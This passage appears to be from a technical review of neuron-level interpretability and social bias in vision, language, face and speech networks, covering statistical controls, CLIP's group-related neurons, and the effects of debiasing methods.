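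That difference fails because it barely penalizes a label that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 100 texts about Latin Americans and 0 on 9,900 other texts, and that half of the 100 are about Mexicans. With the correct label, "Latin Americans", the difference is 1. With the label "Mexicans", it is 1 − 50/9,950, or 0.995, because the 50 texts that label misses are averaged with 9,900 others. Intersection over union, a measure that passed, divides the number of texts that have the label and also activate the neuron by the number that do either. It gives 1 for "Latin Americans" and 0.5 for "Mexicans". Checking only the neuron's top texts has the opposite weakness of accepting labels that are too broad, such as "people", which would fit all of them.

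Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that some tests of feature and neuron descriptions contain clues to the answers. In one common test, a language model sees a text with certain tokens marked and decides whether they fit the description. The software that built one large set of these tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the wrong examples and 1.9 in the right ones. A rule based only on the number of marks, given how many the wrong examples had, was right 96.9% of the time, against 83.8% for the language models. Those descriptions were of sparse autoencoder features, but Chen also examined 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest extracts first. Predicting high activation for those five and zero for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's predictions, which used the descriptions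 but not the order, had an average correlation of 0.160.

The descriptions do contain real information. When a commercial model used them to predict the activations of autoencoder features on new texts, without the clues about position, its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. The correlation was 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions. Chen also did not show that published comparisons between methods were wrong. But a score means little unless it is compared with the score that a shuffled description, or a rule that ignores the description, gets on the same test. This also applies to the descriptions that AI agents wrote in 2026.

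### Patterns in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because its methods can find plausible patterns in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

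One experiment in the paper trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT did much better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained network was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. An untrained network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and words such as "wonderful" and "awful" reveal much of the sentiment. The probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. The results did trend upward in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a difference.

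The test itself is simple. The researcher runs the whole analysis on B untrained networks, counts how many score at least as high as the trained one, and computes

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1)

With 100 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with random weights. In many cases, automated descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. However, features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language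 model unchanged but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

However, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) reports neurons in TabPFN, a model for tables of data, that were moderately selective for single concepts, and more so than chance would explain.

### Testing every neuron in a model

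Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Suppose a researcher compares every neuron's activations on texts about two ethnic groups and keeps those with a p-value below 0.001. Even if no neuron distinguished the groups, the test would flag about 459 of them. The most extreme would typically have a p-value of around two in a million, which would look like very strong evidence in a paper that mentioned only that neuron. Repeating the search for ten pairs of groups would produce about 4,590 false findings.

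The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5%, each neuron needs a p-value below 0.05 / 458,752, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. A less strict approach is to accept some false findings and estimate their share. If 2,000 neurons pass the original threshold of 0.001, up to 459 of them, or 23%, are probably false findings.

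A neuron can pass the strict threshold and still be a poor guide to which group a text belongs to. With 1,000 texts per group, the neuron's average activations for the two groups need to differ by only about 0.24 standard deviations. If its activations follow a bell curve, the best activation cutoff would identify the group correctly just 55% of the time. A paper should therefore report both the p-value and how well the neuron separates the groups.

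The correction also does not help when the texts differ in something besides the group. If the texts about one group are mostly war reports and those about the other are mostly recipes, thousands of neurons will differ for reasons unrelated to ethnicity, and more data will only make their p-values smaller.

### Controls for a group neuron

If a researcher finds an MLP neuron and the Wikipedia passages that activate it most strongly are all about Somalia, they have to rule out several other explanations before claiming that it represents Somali people.

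The pattern may be specific to Wikipedia, as with neuron 221. The researcher should choose the label using one collection of text and then test it on others, such as news, novels and forum posts. The test should include passages about Somalis that barely activate the neuron and passages on other subjects that activate it strongly. Otherwise a label that is too narrow or too broad can pass the test.

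Many Wikipedia passages about Somalia concern war, so the neuron may be responding to war. To hold the topic constant, the researcher can compare sentences that differ only in the group, such as "The Somali nurse finished her shift" and "The Norwegian nurse finished her shift". Sentences about Kenyans and Ethiopians would show whether the label should be "East Africa" instead. These sentences are artificial, so the researcher also needs natural texts about each group on the same range of subjects.

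If annotators also find a pattern for most random neurons and directions, finding one for this neuron means little. They should label this neuron and the random neurons and directions without knowing which is which. An ablation experiment should compare the neuron with others from the same layer that are about as active, since removing any active neuron may change the output.

A neuron in an untrained network may respond to the token "Somali" simply because that token has its own vector. The fairest comparison is between the most selective neuron in the trained network and the most selective neuron in each of many untrained copies. This also corrects for searching through 458,752 neurons, because every network has the same number of chances to produce a highly selective one. If the trained network does no better, its neuron may still detect the word, but there is no evidence that training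 gave it a concept of Somali people. A harder test would use passages that mention Mogadishu or Somali names without the word "Somali".

To claim that the model also uses the neuron, the researcher has to change the neuron's activation and show that answers about Somalis change as predicted, while answers about other groups and subjects mostly stay the same.

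## People, regions and religions in CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained them on captioned images from the internet to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched images and captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a doctor", and picks the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

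Captions often mention people, places, religion or politics, so matching them to images takes some cultural knowledge. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for that knowledge in single neurons. They studied only CLIP's image network, mostly in a mid-sized version called RN50-x4, which has 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer. Many of these neurons responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name, much like the Halle Berry cell in the human brain.

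### How they labelled the neurons

Three of the methods Goh and colleagues used show only what activates a neuron most. In feature visualization, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. If the neuron responds to several kinds of image, the result can be a meaningless mixture, so they steered it towards a theme such as faces, text or buildings. For faces, they trained a linear probe on an earlier layer to tell faces from ordinary images, then used the probe's weights to favour face-like results. They also collected the dataset images that most activated each neuron. Finally, they turned English words into pictures of text and recorded which words most activated each neuron, which works because the image network had learned to read text in images.

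The fourth method covers a neuron's whole range. The researchers divided the range into equal intervals, from the most negative activation to the highest, and searched for images until they had a fixed number in each. For the extreme intervals they had to check millions of images. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron. (Nick Cammarata, who labelled more than 1,500 images for the project, returned to the question of what neurons mean in 2026.) The labels give an estimate of how likely a category is at each level of activation:

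P(category | interval) ≈ images in the interval with that label / all labelled images in the interval

These estimates measure how reliably the neuron's firing indicates its subject, but not how often it fails to fire for images of that subject. Suppose that 100 images in a million show a certain politician, and that a neuron fires strongly for 60 of them and for no other images. Every image in the top interval would show that politician. The other 40 would be among the hundreds of thousands of images near zero, where a sample of a few dozen would almost certainly include none of them.

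### The census and the families

Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable. They judged another 18% polysemantic but with recognisable parts, and could not explain the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is wide, from 64% to 88%.

The researchers made these judgements themselves. They had the impression that neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, but gave no figures. Measuring this in CLIP would have made the 76% more informative, because random directions did as well as neurons in BERT. The BERT result may not carry over, though, since CLIP's neurons have an activation function, unlike those BERT coordinates.

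Several families of neurons in CLIP relate to social groups. Religion neurons respond to a faith's symbols, buildings and texts. Gender neurons respond to people who present as a particular gender and to things associated with it, and other neurons respond to age. One neuron responds to the Pride flag, rainbows and the word "LGBT", though Goh and colleagues saw no evidence that CLIP detects anyone's sexual orientation from their face. They also found neurons linked to disability, pregnancy and parenthood. CLIP mostly represents ethnicity through region neurons, which respond to the faces most common in a particular part of the world.

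A few of the polysemantic neurons respond to subjects that are only superficially related. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. If a researcher tested it only with pictures of Asian countries, it would look like an ordinary region neuron.

### The Trump neuron

CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each person. Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. OpenAI had collected the training data in 2019, during his first term as president.

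A neuron in CLIP fired for photographs and caricatures of Donald Trump and for "Make America Great Again" hats. The researchers labelled about 650 images from across the neuron's range of activations, which they measured in standard deviations from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Images of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, activated the neuron more weakly.

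At the other end of the range, images about Black and gay rights had strongly negative activations. Only four of the labelled images were about these topics, so the researchers ran a second test. They searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each before looking at any activations. Most had activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. were consistently at −4 or below, while an image of Black teenagers raising their fists was at −2.5.

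Over its full range, the neuron roughly measures how strongly an image is associated with Donald Trump. It responds most strongly to Trump himself, more weakly to his associates, and negatively to movements that many people see as opposed to him. The top images alone show only the first of these responses.

The neuron's negative activations probably matter less to CLIP's output than to our understanding of the neuron. Goh and colleagues measured activations before ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The neuron therefore passes on the same value for a photograph of King as for any other image with a negative activation.

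### Region neurons

Region neurons respond to many kinds of evidence about a place, including country and city names, architecture, clothing, wildlife, script and famous people. Many also fire for the corresponding part of an unlabeled world map. Some cover a whole hemisphere, and others only part of a country, such as the West Coast of the United States.

To count region neurons, Goh and colleagues looked at the five words that most activated each neuron. In RN50-x4, 64 neurons (2.5%) had five explicitly geographic words. This method misses neurons whose top words are only implicitly regional, such as "hockey" for Canada, so they put the true share at about 4%, or up to 8% on a looser definition. The regions that have a neuron vary between models. Every model they examined had one for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom.

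About 4% of the regional neurons were for Africa, which has 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people by the researchers' figures. RN50-x4 had three neurons for different parts of the continent, while some Western countries had their own neuron, or several for different areas. These counts are a poor measure of what the network can recognise. OpenAI reported when it announced the research that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but that nobody could find a San Francisco neuron.

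The researchers studied one of the Africa neurons closely, labelling more than 400 images. They call it the East Africa neuron, although the country name that activates it most is Ghana, which is in West Africa. The images that activated it most strongly mainly showed flags, country names and other national symbols, such as television network logos. Most of the images that activated it at medium strength were related to ethnicity and showed people of African descent.

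Goh and colleagues suggest this happens because a photograph of a person always contains some evidence of ethnicity, but ethnicity is only weak evidence of a region. A flag is much stronger evidence and much rarer. Medium activations are also far more common than strong ones, because activations tend to become exponentially rarer as they grow. If they became half as common with each additional standard deviation, an activation of 5 standard deviations would be about a thousand times as common as one of 15. The top images would therefore suggest a neuron for African countries, even though it usually fires in response to what people look like.

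Even a full activation profile is only correlational evidence. Sharkey and colleagues point out this limitation for top-activating examples. For example, a photo of a street in Accra may contain faces, clothing and shop signs, and the labels alone do not show which of these the neuron responded to.

### Terrorism, immigration and race

Some neurons respond mainly to another subject and more weakly to a region. For example, a neuron for entrepreneurship fires for California. A weak response to part of one map could easily be an accident, so Goh and colleagues recommend checking that such a neuron fires for the same region on several maps and for the names of places there.

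These neurons included one for immigration that responds to Latin America and one for terrorism that responds to the Middle East. Pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid" activated a neuron that also responded to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". OpenAI describes a "Middle East" neuron, number 1895, associated with terrorism. This may be the same neuron with a different label.

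To see whether the association was limited to one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared words using the whole layer. They took the activations for a picture of each word and subtracted the average over pictures of 10,000 English words, to remove what all such pictures have in common. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, largely because both pictures show black text on white. After the subtraction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52, the highest they saw for any word that did not contain "terror". Ablating the terrorism neuron would therefore be unlikely to remove the association.

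OpenAI also reports that neuron 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and compares this to earlier systems' photo-tagging errors, which it considers unacceptable. The announcement does not include an activation profile for this neuron, so it is unclear whether the neuron responds to a visual property the images share or has two separate meanings. The risk is similar either way, because later parts of the network could not use this neuron to tell a person from an animal.

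### From association to behavior

Goh and colleagues say that a neuron for a sensitive subject does not make a network prejudiced. One neuron they found responds to hate speech and sexual content, and they suggest it might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. They treat such neurons as warning signs that help researchers decide where to look for bias.

A neuron affects CLIP's output through the weight that a caption gives it. Ignoring where things are in the image, the score for an image and a caption is approximately

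score = xᵀWt / (|x| |t|)

where x is the list of neuron activations, t is a vector for the caption, and W is a matrix that training has fixed. The product Wt contains one weight per neuron. If a neuron's weight is positive, its firing raises the score of that caption.

Goh and colleagues calculated these weights for captions such as "I am feeling pressured" and used a sparse classifier to pick out the neurons that best distinguished each emotion. A neuron for Asian culture contributed to "pressured", the LGBT neuron to "accepted", and a neuron for overweight people to "confident". For each emotion they illustrated, they artificially raised the top neuron's activation on a blank image and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This is causal evidence that single neurons can influence the choice of caption, but it does not show how often a group neuron changes the caption for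 a real photograph.

Other tests examine CLIP's outputs rather than its neurons. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI researchers had CLIP classify photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset labeled by race, gender and age. The possible answers were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels, such as "thief", and four non-human ones, including "gorilla". CLIP assigned a non-human label to 4.9% of all the faces and to about 14% of those of Black people, while the rate for every other racial group was below 8%. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) gives the crime-related rates by racial category, which range from 1.3% to 24.9%.

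The non-human labels seem to fit neuron 1257, but Goh and colleagues do not report testing whether removing the neuron made these errors rarer. In the same tests, the errors also depended on which labels were offered. CLIP was particularly likely to give people under 20 a crime-related or non-human label, but adding "child" to the possible answers drastically reduced both kinds of error, even though the neurons and their associations stayed the same.

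A model can also make one of the two kinds of error much more often than the other. *DataComp* (2023) reports the same test on later CLIP-style models trained on other data. These models gave a non-human label to at most 0.1% of the faces in any group, but still classified a significant share of people as criminals.

### Neurons that turn images into words

CLIP learns from images and text together. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, found that neurons can respond to both without this joint training. They studied a captioning system built from BEIT, an image network trained without text, and GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, converts BEIT's output into vectors that GPT-J can take as input. GPT-J's weights stay fixed.

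To find the neurons that contributed to a word in a caption, the researchers gave each MLP neuron a score:

score = z × ∂y/∂z

Here z is the neuron's value before the activation function, and y is the logit of the word. The derivative measures how much the logit changes when z changes slightly, so the product roughly estimates what the neuron contributes compared with when z is zero. They then applied the logit lens to the output vectors of the top neurons. One neuron in layer 14 was active on the parts of an image that showed a horse, and it promoted "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

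Ablating the 6,400 top-scoring neurons for an image, about 1.4% of GPT-J's total, cut the probability of the caption's first noun by 80% on average. Ablating the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. So the link between image and word depends on particular neurons, although thousands are involved. The experiment used everyday photographs and objects and did not examine social groups.

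### Gender, race and age across many units

Later work has measured how widely information about social groups is spread within CLIP. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested an earlier debiasing method called SFID on the 512 numbers that make up CLIP's final vector for an image. SFID finds the 100 coordinates that best predict an attribute, such as gender, and replaces each with a neutral value, the coordinate's average over photographs that a classifier is unsure about.

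Zhao and colleagues then trained new linear probes on the altered vectors. For comparison, they also repeatedly trained a classifier for the attribute and deleted the directions it used. The table gives the probes' accuracy on FairFace, in percent.

| Attribute | Original | 100 coordinates replaced | 5 directions removed | 10 directions removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7 | 94.0 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
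| Race (7 groups) | 71.4 | 70.9 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 14.3 |
| Age (9 groups) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 11.1 |

Replacing a fifth of the coordinates barely affected the probes, while removing five directions had a large effect. The coordinates were also not specific to one attribute. Of the top 100 for gender, 37 were also in the top 100 for race, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Only 40 of the top 100 for gender were the same on a second dataset. These coordinates are outputs of the final layer, not neurons with an activation function, so these results do not rule out selective neurons earlier in the network.

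SFID nevertheless reduced the gender imbalance in CLIP's results by 57% when Zhao and colleagues searched a set of photographs using gender-neutral captions. Removing five directions reduced it by 59%. A likely explanation is that a new probe can learn to use the 412 coordinates that SFID leaves unchanged, whereas CLIP's method of comparing images with captions is fixed. A method can therefore make a system's output fairer while leaving nearly all the information about gender in place.

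*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) found gender bias concentrated in attention heads, which are larger than single neurons and move information between parts of the image. The study used a transformer version of CLIP with 384 heads. When the model sorted photographs of people into 42 occupations, it labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors.

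The researchers chose four heads whose output was similar to the vectors for words such as "woman" or "man". They ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over all the images. The share of female doctors that the model classified correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, and one head in the last layer accounted for most of the change. Across all occupations, the effect was small. Cramér's V, which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 when the relationship is as strong as possible, fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381.

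The change that improved results for doctors also lowered accuracy for nurses by 5.4 percentage points. The same procedure found three heads for age, but ablating them hardly changed the bias. Yasser and colleagues set the thresholds for choosing heads using the same bias score they report, which may have inflated the results somewhat. The comparison with random heads partly checks for this.

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to break CLIP's vectors into features. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines a gender classifier trained on CLIP's vectors for photographs of celebrities. Raising a feature for beards pushed the classifier towards "male", and raising one for blonde hair pushed it towards "female". In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed the features that respond more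 to images than to text. This lowered the average probability of a photograph's original gender label from 0.834 to 0.785, and the effect was about three times as large for women as for men. Removing random features lowered the average to 0.815, so more than a third of the drop was not specific to the chosen features.

### Debiasing with features selected by group

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, February 2026) used such features to reduce bias directly. Its method, DebiasLens, adds a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of CLIP's image network, text network, or both. The researchers trained the image autoencoder on faces from FairFace without using the labels for gender, age or race. They call its features "social neurons", although these are not neurons of CLIP itself.

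They use the labels to select features. For each group, such as women, they list the features that are active in at least 90% of its photographs. They remove any feature that also meets this threshold for another group with the same kind of label, in this case men. They then choose the remaining feature with the highest average activation in the group.

This rule is less strict than it sounds. A feature that is active for 91% of women and 89% of men would pass, because it is one point below the threshold for men. The rule also leaves out how strongly a feature fires in the other group. The top-activating faces suggest that the chosen features respond to recognisable groups, but this evidence has the same weakness as the top images for the Trump neuron.

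To debias an image, An and colleagues set the selected features to zero and have the autoencoder rebuild the vector. They then mix the result with the original:

new vector = α × rebuilt vector + (1 − α) × original vector

In most of their experiments, α is 0.6. They tested the method by searching for faces with neutral descriptions and measuring how uneven the top 1,000 results were. Their score, Max Skew, is usually the logarithm of the ratio of the most over-represented group's share of the results to its expected share. They multiply it by 100. If 62% of the results were men when an even split would be 50%, the score would be 100 × ln(0.62/0.50), or about 22.

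For descriptions with adjectives, one version of CLIP had a gender score of 21.9. Applying DebiasLens to the image network lowered it to 14.2, and applying it to the text network lowered it to 7.1. For occupations, the score fell from 33.5 to 21.5 with the image network and to 16.2 with the text network. For activities, applying DebiasLens to the image network made almost no difference (19.8 before and 20.0 after). Some less interpretable methods did better on occupations and activities. In a larger CLIP model, DebiasLens on the image network beat a method that selects CLIP's own neurons on all four types of description, for instance with 20.4 against 23.5 for occupations.

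The most informative test compares the selected features with random ones. The table gives the image network's Max Skew (lower is better) after An and colleagues turned off one set or the other.

| Bias measured | Random features off, α = 0.6 | Matching features off, α = 0.6 | Random features off, α = 1 | Matching features off, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Age | 95.8 | 83.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 |
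| Race | 61.0 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 43.5 |

The selected features made a clear difference for age and race, but for gender they did almost no better than random ones. With α at 1, turning off the age features even reduced gender bias more (to 9.2) than turning off the gender features did. Most of the improvement in gender bias on the image side therefore seems to come from passing the vector through the autoencoder, which loses some information whichever features are turned off. An and colleagues attribute the effect of the age features to a correlation between age and gender in the data, and found that 40% of the 25 age features were skewed towards one gender.

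The loss of information also lowered CLIP's accuracy on an easy test with ten kinds of object, from 99.5% to 97.5% with α at 0.6 on the image network, to 88.6% at 0.8, and to 59.1% at 1. The researchers also applied the method to InternVL2, a model that answers questions about images. The share of questions to which it answered "yes" at significantly different rates for men and women fell by 40% to 50%. Its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 537 to 478, while its score for perception fell only from 1,647 to 1,617.

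As with SFID, most of the information about gender remained after debiasing. A classifier predicted a person's gender with 95.9% accuracy from the original vectors and 95.2% from the debiased ones (α = 0.6). For race, the figures were 71.0% and 70.8%.

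## Gender in networks that recognize faces and voices

Face recognition networks are trained for a narrower task than CLIP. They turn each photograph into a vector, called an embedding, and training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. Training uses no gender labels, but a simple classifier can predict gender from the embeddings. Studies of these networks, and of similar ones for voices, show how much of that information a single unit carries.

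### Identity and gender in the same units

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. Its embedding has 512 numbers, which they call units. They tested the network on 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people (one passage in the paper gives 22,357). To see how many units a task needs, they drew 50 random sets of 256 units, 50 of 128, and so on down to two.

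The identity measure was how often two photographs of one person scored as more similar than two photographs of different people, with chance at 0.5. All 512 units together scored almost 1, while 16 random units scored 0.95, four scored 0.80 and two scored 0.72. The choice of units made little difference. The units were not simply duplicates of one another, since 95% of the correlations between pairs were below 0.17 in absolute value.

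Gender needed more units. A linear classifier with all 512 was right about 91.1% of the photographs, and its accuracy fell steadily as the sets shrank. (About 57% of the photographs show men, so always answering "male" would be right 57% of the time.)

Parde and colleagues then ran an analysis of variance on each unit. This technique divides the variation in a unit's activation into differences between groups and differences within them:

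r² = variation between groups / total variation

An r² of 1 would mean that the group completely determines the activation. The table gives the results for identity, gender and viewpoint (how far the head is turned).

| Property | Units with a significant difference | Average r² | Highest r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| Gender | 71.5% | 0.45% | 4.1% |
| Viewpoint | 54.7% | 0.20% | 1.8% |

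Each person has one gender label, so the variation that identity explains includes everything gender explains. Identity's share is also inflated because it divides the photographs into 3,531 groups, and that many groups would appear to explain about 16% of the variation even in pure noise. Correcting for this lowers identity's share from 69.1% to about 63%, which is still far more than gender explains.

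### A significant unit and an informative one

How can gender make a significant difference to most units and explain under half a percent of their variation? A significance test asks whether a difference is too large to be an accident of sampling, and such accidents get smaller as the number of photographs grows. For two groups, the test statistic is

F = (N − 2) × r² / (1 − r²)

where N is the number of photographs. With Parde and colleagues' Bonferroni correction for 512 units, F has to exceed about 15. With 22,248 photographs, an r² of 0.07% is enough. With 200 photographs it would take about 7%, more than gender explained in any of the units.

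At the average r² of 0.45%, a unit's mean activations for men and women differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. If the activations are normally distributed and the two groups are equally common, the best threshold on such a unit classifies gender correctly 53% of the time, and the best threshold on the unit with the highest r² does so only 58% of the time. This is a real example of a distributed code like the one in the earlier example of 100 weak neurons. If the 512 units were independent and all had the average r², together they would classify gender correctly about 94% of the time, close to the 91.1% that Parde and colleagues measured.

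The test also treated every photograph as an independent observation, although there were about six per person and photographs of one person produce similar activations. This makes the p-values too small. If people were labelled by whether their birthday fell on an even date, a rough calculation suggests that about 6% of the units would show a "significant" difference, only because each person's photographs share a label. The 71.5% for gender is far above that, so the finding still holds, but a search for group neurons that uses several inputs per person should treat each person as one observation.

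Parde and colleagues imagine a neurophysiologist recording from these units one at a time, as researchers do in monkeys. Most units would seem to respond most strongly to certain individuals, and none to gender. The neurophysiologist would naturally but mistakenly conclude that the network had discarded gender.

### Gender as a direction

Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis to look beyond single units. This method finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on until there are 512 directions. It uses no labels, and it loses no information because it only rotates the axes.

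Unlike the units, these directions differed sharply in the information they carried. Identity information was strongest in the first directions, along which the embeddings vary most. Gender information peaked in two ranges, roughly the 2nd to 10th and the 164th to 202nd directions, and viewpoint information peaked at about the 220th to 230th. Classifiers trained on 30 neighbouring directions at a time classified gender most accurately in the same two ranges where gender information peaked.

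Directions can separate information that single units mix. Suppose one unit outputs w + g and another outputs w − g, where w depends on the width of the face and g on gender. If w varies much more than g, gender is hard to read from either unit alone. But subtracting the second output from the first gives 2g, which depends only on gender. In the real network, every unit was about equally aligned with the directions for identity, gender and viewpoint, so each unit mixed all three.

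Parde and colleagues conclude that meaning lies in directions and that we shouldn't expect single units to be meaningful. This is hardly surprising for this layer, because the network compares faces by the angle between their embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves those angles unchanged, so the 512 axes are no more special than the coordinates of a residual stream. Neurons in earlier layers could still be more selective.

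It is also unclear how far the result extends to networks with other training goals. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, repeated the analysis on a second network with a different design and got the same results, but that network had also learned to identify people. They expect that a network trained to classify gender would encode gender much as theirs encodes identity, with a strong signal in every unit. The 0.45% therefore applies to gender learned as a by-product of identifying people. CLIP learned from captions, which often mention whether a person is a man or a woman, and this may be why Goh and colleagues found neurons for gender in it.

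A network that identifies people can't entirely avoid encoding their gender, as Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) prove in *TEMPER*. If an embedding determines who someone is, and each person has one gender label, then the embedding determines the label too. Removing gender must therefore make people harder to identify. Their method applies a linear map to the embeddings from ArcFace, a widely used face recognition system. The map starts from the leading principal components, and training adjusts it until a classifier can no longer predict gender. They trained new classifiers of four kinds to test the result, and the best was right at most 52.5% of the time on people it had not seen. With a strict limit on false matches, the altered embeddings still matched 82.4% of same-person pairs, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method.

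### Race and the other-race effect

Research on race in face networks has mostly examined whole layers rather than single units. Much of it concerns the other-race effect, people's tendency to recognize faces of their own race more accurately than others. Networks show a similar effect, which depends on the faces they were trained on. In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (2019), a network trained only on faces of one race scored 79.2% on new faces of that race, while a network trained only on another race scored 28.9% on the same faces. The two networks relied on different regions of the face, and a network trained on both races used both sets of regions.

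Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, looked for the cause inside VGG-Face, a network whose training set was 87% white and 2% Asian. They retrained its last layer to identify 300 new people, 100 each from white, Black and Asian groups. The retrained network was significantly more accurate for white people than for Asian people, by 0.55 standard deviations. The gap between white and Black people was smaller and just short of significance.

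They then retrained the network on three sets of equal size. It did better on white faces by 0.56 standard deviations after training on 304 white people, and better on Asian faces by 0.38 after training on 304 Asian people. After training on 152 of each, it did not differ significantly between the two. This is good evidence that the mix of training faces causes the effect.

Tian and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between races to how far apart the faces lie in the network's second-to-last layer. In the original VGG-Face, white faces were the most spread out and Black faces the most tightly packed. Across the 300 people, the distance between a person's faces and the average of all faces correlated at 0.58 with how accurately the network named that person. Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*,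 found a similar crowding of other-race faces in recordings of human brain activity. But crowding can't be the whole explanation for VGG-Face, because the network named Black people no less accurately than Asian people, even though Black faces were packed more tightly.

Statistical significance is as poor a guide for race as it is for gender. Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, ran 540 photographs of Asian, Black and white men through VGG-Face and compared the activations in each layer. Activations were already significantly more alike for faces of the same race than for faces of different races in the first layer, which reflects simple image properties such as colour. The three groups were most distinct in the last three layers, where the network represents identity. A significant difference between racial groups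 in an early layer may therefore reflect little more than skin tone or lighting.

Race and gender do not dominate even the final embedding. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial systems on pairs of photographs in which one face had been altered to appear to be of another race or sex. The systems accepted as matches some pairs that people would reject, and the most accurate systems accepted the most. This fits the finding that gender explains little of the variation in Parde and colleagues' network.

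### How many neurons a voice needs

In *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2021) asked how few neurons are enough to read a property from a speech network. They compared two convolutional networks, one trained to identify Arabic dialects and one to recognize speakers, with two transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings. They averaged each neuron's activation over a recording and trained a linear probe on the neurons of all layers at once.

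The researchers ranked the neurons using the probe's weights. For each answer, such as "female" or "Egyptian Arabic", they sorted the neurons by the size of their weights and took the top ones until these made up a chosen share of the total weight. They raised that share step by step until all the neurons were ranked. They then retrained the probe on the top 1%, 5%, 10% and so on of the neurons, until it was about as accurate as with every neuron. For each network, the table gives the share of neurons needed, followed in brackets by the percentage accuracy with those neurons and with the same number of random ones.

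| Network (number of neurons) | Gender | Language (7 options) | Arabic dialect (5 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect identification (11,100) | 5% (98.7, 94.7) | 20% (85.3, 82.5) | 25% (55.4, 50.3) |
| Speaker recognition (11,100) | 50% (96.5, 95.3) | 10% (79.0, 70.0) | 5% (40.8, 37.5) |
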